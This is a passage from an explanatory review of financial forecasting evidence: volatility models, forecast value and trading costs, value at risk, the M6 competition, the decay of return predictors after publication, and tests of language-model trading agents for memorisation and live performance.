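Some foundation models may have seen data from the test period during pretraining. Brini checked for this by comparing each model's accuracy before and after the date of its final file, since it could not have learned anything after that date. None of the nine became significantly worse afterward relative to models that could not have seen future data. The check is weak for the newest models because little test data follows their final files, only 83 trading days for TimesFM 2.5.

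### March 2020

The rankings also depend on whether the test period includes a crisis. Brini split the results at March 1, 2020, just before the worst of the turmoil caused by COVID-19. These are average QLIKE losses:

| Model | 1 day, before | 1 day, after | 22 days, before | 22 days, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.353 | 0.548 |
| HAR with a jump term | 0.199 | 0.231 | 0.344 | 0.580 |
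| TTM | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.360 | 0.535 |

The jump term separates sudden price moves from ordinary volatility, which should help a model predict how long a shock will last. HAR models with such additions had the lowest losses at every horizon before March 2020, but were among the least accurate at the shorter horizons afterward. Brini attributes the decline to the extra inputs, which are themselves estimates and become less reliable when volatility is high. One-month losses rose sharply for all three models, although one-day forecasts from Log-HAR and TTM improved slightly. Daily updates let a forecaster adjust quickly to a crisis, which isn't possible with a forecast made a month ahead.

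### What a better volatility forecast is worth

Brini also estimated how much an investor would gain from each forecast. The hypothetical investor holds one asset with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and wants a steady volatility of 20% a year. When the forecast is 10%, she borrows to invest twice her wealth, and when it is 40%, she invests half of it. After allowing for her dislike of risk, the value of this strategy per year is

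$$U = 0.08\left(\sqrt{x} - \frac{x}{2}\right)$$

where $x$ is realized variance divided by the forecast. A perfect forecast makes $x$ equal to 1 every day and is worth 4% of her wealth a year.

Before trading costs, one-day forecasts from Log-HAR were worth 3.54% a year to this investor. TTM added about 0.02 percentage points. Perfect foresight would have added 0.46, so even a large improvement in accuracy would be worth less than half a percentage point a year.

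Trading costs mattered more than accuracy. With full costs, TTM's advantage grew to about 21 basis points because its forecasts changed less from day to day. The investor traded about 24 times her wealth each year with TTM and 29 times with Log-HAR. With perfect one-day forecasts, she would have traded 73 times her wealth each year, and the forecasts' value would have fallen to 1.6%, below the 2.6% from Log-HAR. These results assume a constant Sharpe ratio. If expected returns did not rise with volatility, reducing the position in turbulent periods would be more valuable than the formula implies.

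### Averaging two forecasts

Averaging forecasts helped here, as it did for the equity premium. The simple average of TTM and Log-HAR had loss ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982 at the three horizons, slightly better than either model alone. It was statistically indistinguishable from the best model for 98% to 100% of assets. One day ahead, it was significantly better than Log-HAR on 35 of the 50 assets, but it significantly beat TTM on no more than 12 at any horizon.

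Averaging the TTM and Log-HAR forecasts improves accuracy only slightly because their errors are so similar, with a median correlation of 0.973 for one-day forecasts. If two forecasts have errors of equal size with that correlation, averaging them reduces the squared error by only $(1-0.973)/2$, or about 1.4%. But the two models were so close in accuracy that this was often enough for the average to beat both.

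Brini also compared the models over successive half-year periods and found that the better one changed about seven times per asset. Always switching to the recent winner would often have meant picking the wrong model. Estimating the best weights from past errors did not help much either, and at 22 days it did worse than using equal weights.

### Forecasting rare losses

Banks often need to know how large a loss might be on a very bad day. Value at risk is the loss that should be exceeded on only a given share of days, such as 1%. To calculate it with a GARCH model, a bank multiplies the model's volatility forecast by a number that depends on the distribution of the shocks. For a normal distribution and 1% of days, that number is 2.33.

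A good volatility forecast can still give a poor estimate of value at risk. Suppose the GARCH variance is exactly right every day, but the shocks follow a Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom and the bank assumes they are normal. Losses will exceed the 1% limit on 1.4% of days. They should exceed a 0.1% limit about once every four years, but will do so on 0.37% of days, or almost once a year.

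Backtesting estimates of extreme losses takes a lot of data because such losses are rare. Over 1,000 days, losses should exceed a correct 1% limit about ten times, but anywhere from four to sixteen times would be unremarkable. If the true rate is 1.5%, a test needs about 3,500 trading days, or 14 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Two models can therefore both pass the standard test even if one estimates extreme losses noticeably better.

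The timing of losses that exceed the limit is also informative. A model with constant volatility might produce the right number of these losses over ten years, but with most of them in two or three months of crisis, when the limit was far too low. If the volatility model is good, they should be scattered at random.

### Volatility implied by option prices

The models so far learn about volatility from past prices. Working backward from option prices, as Merton suggested, gives a forecast made by traders, who can use any information they have. For an option to buy a share at its present price, a common approximation is

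$$\text{option price} \approx 0.4 \times \text{share price} \times \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

where $\sigma$ is yearly volatility and $T$ is the time to expiry in years, ignoring interest and dividends. If the share costs 100 and a one-month option costs 2, the implied volatility is about 17% a year.

One clear advantage of implied volatility over GARCH and HAR is that option prices can reflect upcoming events, such as a company's earnings report or a court ruling on its main patent.

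The main weakness of implied volatility as a forecast is that option prices usually include extra compensation for sellers, who can lose heavily if volatility jumps. For share indexes, this tends to make implied volatility higher on average than the volatility that follows. A forecaster can correct for the average difference, but the compensation also changes over time.

Early tests of whether implied volatility predicts later volatility gave conflicting results. Canina and Figlewski (1993) found almost no relation between the implied volatility of S&P 100 index options and the volatility that followed. Jorion (1995) found that implied volatility forecast currency volatility better than time-series models did, although its forecasts were biased. Christensen and Prabhala (1998) returned to the S&P 100 with a longer record and non-overlapping monthly periods, and found that implied volatility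 was a better forecast than past volatility.

Those studies measured volatility from daily returns, which put models based on past prices at a disadvantage. A variance estimated from 22 daily returns has a standard error of about 30%, and HAR shows how much a more precise measurement can improve a forecast. The 1990s comparisons with past volatility were therefore an easier test than a comparison with HAR would be.

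Researchers also forecast implied volatility, and *Prediction of realized volatility and implied volatility indices* (Gunnarsson, Isern and colleagues, 2024) reviews machine-learning studies that forecast realized or implied volatility. The two kinds of forecast need separate scores because an implied volatility index doesn't only reflect how much volatility traders expect. It can also rise because option sellers demand a higher price for bearing the same risk.

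## Live contests and real-money records

A forecast recorded before the outcome avoids the main weaknesses of a backtest. The forecaster cannot tune a model to prices that do not exist yet, and cannot leave out failed forecasts if someone else keeps the records. Unlike a simulation, a live test also includes competing traders and whatever else moves real prices.

However, live results arrive slowly. An annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 when measured over one year and about 3.6 over four weeks, while the stock market's ratio is about 0.4. Contests also attract many entrants, so the winner may be the luckiest, just as the best of many backtests may be.

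### The M6 competition

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues organized the M6 competition, which ran for twelve four-week rounds from March 2022 to February 2023, and describe it and its results in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023). It covered 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares. Before each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the lowest fifth of the hundred, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio of the assets, which could include short positions. The portfolios were hypothetical and involved no trading costs, but the prizes totaled $300,000.

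The organizers scored forecasts and portfolios separately. For forecasts they used the ranked probability score:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(Q_k - F_k)^2$$

Here $F_k$ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in one of the lowest $k$ fifths, and $Q_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores zero. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%, which scores 0.16 on average. Putting all the probability on one fifth chosen at random scores 0.32 on average, so overconfidence makes the score worse. For portfolios, the score was the return divided by its volatility, and the benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

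Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark, and 11 (6.7%) beat both. That is the share expected if the two abilities were unrelated, since 23.3% of 28.8% is 6.7%. Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04.

Some teams seemed to forecast better than chance. Three beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve rounds, whereas the expected number would have been 0.04 if each round had been a coin toss. But the gains were small, and none of the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the benchmark's forecasting score by more than 2.2%.

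A team could achieve a gain of that size without knowing the direction of any price. Suppose a volatile stock has a 30% chance of landing in the top fifth, the same chance of landing in the bottom fifth, and chances of 15%, 10% and 15% for the fifths between them. A forecaster who knows these probabilities scores 0.183 on average for that stock, nearly 3% better than the 0.188 from equal probabilities, but has no reason to buy the stock rather than short it. Predictable volatility may therefore partly explain why forecasting scores and investment returns were unrelated.

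The contest was also a less demanding test of professional methods than you would expect from the number of entrants. Only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in every round, and 39 never changed their first one. Makridakis and colleagues carried old entries forward, so many later forecasts were months old.

### Luck and tactics in M6

The best team had a Sharpe ratio of 2.58. That would be remarkable over a decade, but over a single year the best of 163 independent teams with no skill would reach about 2.7 on average. The real teams' portfolios tended to move together, which would lower that figure somewhat.

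Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the teams' Sharpe ratios differed by more than luck would explain and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.926). One year of results is too little to show that all the teams were equally good. In Staněk's simulations, a team whose expected return relative to its risk was almost double the market's finished in the top ten only 15% of the time.

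Tactics also affected the ranking. About three quarters of all positions were long, so most portfolios rose and fell together, and a team with many short positions was more likely to end up far from the rest. Teams with a below-median share of long positions were more common at the bottom of the ranking, but they also had an 11% chance of finishing in the top ten, compared with 1% for the others. Staněk designed an entry that adjusted its short positions to maximize its chance of winning. In simulations it came first three times as often as a typical entry, even though its expected return was negative.

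Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, looked for teams with a significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market or other benchmarks does not explain. (This alpha is unrelated to the α in a GARCH model.) With 163 tests at the 5% level, about eight should be significant by luck, half of them positive. They found twelve, eleven of them negative. A joint test rejected the hypothesis that every team's alpha was zero, but such tests can mislead with so many teams and so few days. In simulations with equally skilled teams, Staněk found that the uncorrected version of his own test rejected equal skill every time.

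Past results did not help in choosing a team. An investor who put $100 into the previous month's ten best teams, and switched every month, would have ended with $87.46, while one who followed the ten worst would have ended with $106.95. These results give no support for backing recent winners, though eleven monthly choices are too few to justify backing losers.

### What happens to predictors after publication

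Published research provides a much longer test. Once a paper reports a predictor of stock returns, the rule is fixed, and researchers can check whether it keeps working on later prices.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that published studies had used to predict which stocks would do better than others. Long–short portfolios based on these variables earned average returns that were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication than during the sample, and 58% lower after publication. At those rates, a predictor that earned 1% a month in the original sample would have earned 0.74% a month from then until publication and 0.42% afterward.

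The gap between the sample's end and publication helps separate the effect of luck from the effect of trading. Researchers tend to publish predictors that did well partly by luck in their sample, and that luck disappears as soon as the sample ends, whereas traders can act on a paper only once they have read it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treated the 26% drop before publication as an upper limit on the effect of luck, since some traders may have seen early drafts. They attributed the further drop of 32 percentage points to trading on the published result.

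They also found that returns fell more for predictors that had looked most profitable. This fits both explanations, because traders would choose those predictors first, and they are also the most likely to owe their success to luck. Returns held up better in stocks that are costly or risky to trade. Competition should be weaker in those stocks, so this finding is better evidence that trading reduced the returns.

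Evidence from other countries also suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Predictors that were accidents of American data should not have worked in other countries. Traders may have acted on the research mainly in the United States, where trading is cheap.

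*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, a follow-up by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann first released in 2022 and revised since, makes the role of publication less clear. They generated about 29,000 accounting ratios by computer and kept those with a t-statistic above 2. About half of the predictability remained after the original sample periods, both for these ratios and for published predictors. Traders could not have learned about most of the computer-generated ratios from a paper. Luck in the original sample or market-wide changes, such as cheaper trading and faster computers, could explain the ratios' decline. Some of the ratios may also resemble published predictors closely enough to have lost value with them.

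The data do not establish how much of the decline comes from each cause, but the size of the decline matters more to a forecaster. If a strategy's average return halves while its volatility stays the same, its Sharpe ratio also halves, and distinguishing the strategy from luck takes four times as many years.

### Language models that remember the test period

Backtests have an additional problem when the forecaster is a language model. A regression fitted to data up to 2021 contains no information about 2022, but a language model released in 2026 was probably trained on news stories, company reports and commentary about 2022, many of them written after the outcome was known. Giving it only the headlines available on a certain day does not remove that information.

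Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much one model had memorized about past stock moves. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the names of individual stocks and 20-day periods in 2022, but no market data, and asked how each stock had moved. The rank correlation between the model's answers and the actual moves was 0.69. The direction was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and not significantly different from zero.

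Remembering the past does not necessarily improve a model's trading. When Wang gave the same model market data and asked for a forecast, adding the real names did not improve the forecast. The main difference in runs with real names was that the portfolios held more stock.

Other studies report a larger effect. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents, programs that rely on a language model to decide what to buy and sell. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. Their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the middle two quarters of 2021, although the market returned between 13% and 14% in both periods.

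That decline is weak evidence of memorization. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that market conditions also differ before and after a cutoff, so a drop in performance alone cannot identify memorization. A half-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, and the results of five agents that use the same model in the same market are not independent.

A cleaner approach is to train a model only on text written before the test period. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes one such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct. A long–short portfolio based on its forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. This is 54% to 62% of their ratios, so at least that share of the apparent predictability seems to be genuine. The rest may be hindsight, or the unrestricted models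 may be better at reading news.

Hiding company names and dates is an easier remedy, but Ren and colleagues cite research in which models worked them out from small clues. A live test avoids the problem.

### AI models in live markets

Several groups began running live tests in 2025. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrencies. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that all six had the same prompts and that the contest lasted just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances, which ranged from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 MAX to $4,126 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Together, the models lost about 30% of the combined $60,000.

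Model rankings change from one contest to another. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena with a gain of about 5%. In a live currency-trading test at the University of Hong Kong, however, a DeepSeek model lost 15.1% while a Qwen model gained 9.9%. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models for 50 days in the stock market and in prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, and found that success in one did not carry over to the other.

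*When Agents Trade* (2025) was more favorable, finding that agents in live trading often beat buying and holding the same asset, though results varied widely by agent and asset. One agent gained 8.6% on Tesla and 9.5% on the drug company BioMarin. But results for single stocks depend heavily on a few price moves, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would do on another stock.

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same methods in a backtest, then on live prices and then with real money. The initial 32 methods, which included boosted trees, neural networks and language models, traded up to ten large cryptocurrencies. The researchers chose settings using 2024 data and ran the backtest on 2025 data. Fourteen methods then moved to paper trading, which uses simulated money at live prices, and the four with the best results by late August 2026 received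 real money. Every stage included fees of 0.05% to 0.10% per trade.

| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Paper trading, June 4 to September 21, 2026 | Real money, August 24 to September 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | +30.4% | +11.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | +41.9% | +27.5% | −0.8% |
| LSTM (neural network) | +32.9% | +34.1% | −0.3% |
| TRA (neural network) | +25.1% | −3.0% | −14.7% |
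| Qwen (language model) | −68.6% | +37.8% | +3.7% |

With real money, none of the four beat holding Bitcoin, and only Qwen made a profit. Results changed more between the first two stages, the 2025 backtest and paper trading. Eight of the fourteen methods in paper trading were boosted trees or neural networks trained on market data. All eight had made money in the backtest, with a median return of 36.0%, but their median return in paper trading was −9.8%. The other six, mostly based on language models, had all lost money in the backtest but made money in paper trading.

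Yu and colleagues also ran a backtest over the same months as the paper trading. One neural network that had gained 30% in the 2025 backtest lost 46% in the new backtest and 47% in paper trading. The methods' results depended much more on the period than on whether they were backtested or paper traded, so poor trade execution does not explain the reversal.

Execution mattered more when real money was involved. The average gap between intended and actual trade prices was about six times as large as in paper trading. Over the same four weeks, Qwen gained 10.1% on paper and 3.7% with real money. Part of that difference could also be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

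The real-money stage was too short to measure skill. Qwen's account had a volatility of about 32% a year, so its return over four weeks would typically be 9 percentage points above or below its average. For Bitcoin, the four-week figure is about 11 points. Luck alone could therefore easily produce a difference of eight points between the two.

### More trades than a live test can provide

Because live tests are so short, Wang built a replay that tries to keep out information from the future. Agents traded 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. They received each headline only after it was published and traded at the next day's opening price, with costs included. Some runs hid names and dates. The 2026 data came wholly or partly after the models' training cutoffs.

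Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good earnings news and shorted it after bad. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% per trade when it used the correct times. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the calendar-date test was trading at prices set before the news.

Wang ran six language models 91 times in total, and no run had a significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as growth stocks, accounted for a median of 78% of the return. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of random choices from the same industry on the same day, where 50 would indicate no skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only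 8.7 points, so a contest that runs each model once cannot rank most of them reliably.

The replay also suggests why some agents appear to do well in a falling market. Agents with hidden names held, on average, only 44% of their money in stocks in 2022, so they lost less than the S&P 500 without choosing better stocks. *StockBench* (2025), a four-month backtest on data from after the models' training cutoffs, found that most models beat a buy-and-hold return of 0.4% and all had smaller peak-to-trough losses. Holding cash could explain much of the reduction in losses.

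A single run in Wang's replay could fail to detect a useful edge, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7% a year. The average alpha across all runs was −2.3%, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a substantial positive edge unlikely for these models. The six models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so the result may not apply to the most capable models. The agents also had only prices, indicators and news about very large companies, which many other traders follow.

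### The records of investment funds

Professional funds have decades-long records that include real costs. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, regularly compares active funds (those that try to beat an index) with the index and includes funds that have since closed. In its scorecard for the end of 2024, about 65% of active funds holding large US companies trailed the S&P 500 that year, and about 90% did over 15 years.

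Costs alone could produce much of that pattern. Suppose a fund's managers have no skill, its costs are 1% a year, and its return typically differs from the index by 4 percentage points a year in either direction. It will trail the index in about 60% of single years and 83% of 15-year periods. The scorecard is therefore strong evidence that few funds forecast well enough to cover their costs, but not that their forecasts contain no information.

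A few investors have done far better. Makridakis and colleagues cite Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, whose shares gained about 20% a year from 1965 to 2022, compared with 10% for the S&P 500. Nearly all of that advantage came before 2003. Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen (2018), in *Buffett's Alpha*, attributed much of the record to borrowed money and a preference for safe, cheap, high-quality stocks. Buffett's success is therefore not evidence that past prices predict future ones.

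Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is more relevant, because it trades on statistical patterns in market data. Cornell (2020), in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, calculated a compound return of 63.3% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. If a fund with no skill made money in 70% of years, its chance of 31 winning years in a row would be about one in 63,000. Luck is not a plausible explanation for such a record, given that the returns were also so high.

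Medallion's record shows that someone has found profitable patterns, but not what they are or how predictable each return is. As in the stock-ranking backtests, a very small edge over many trades could be enough to produce its returns, especially with borrowed money. The fund has limited its size and closed to outside investors, which suggests that only a certain amount of money can be traded profitably on these patterns. Renaissance's funds for outsiders reportedly lost between a fifth and a third of their value in 2020, while Medallion gained 76%.

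The public also sees a selective sample of such records. Hedge funds choose whether to report returns to commercial databases, and many start reporting only after a few good years, so the average reported return is too high. Medallion's figures come mainly from a journalist's book, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (Zuckerman, 2019), because the firm publishes little. Some impressive records are false. Schneider and colleagues note that a fund that fed money to Bernard Madoff reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.47 from December 1990 to October 2008, two months before his fraud came to light.
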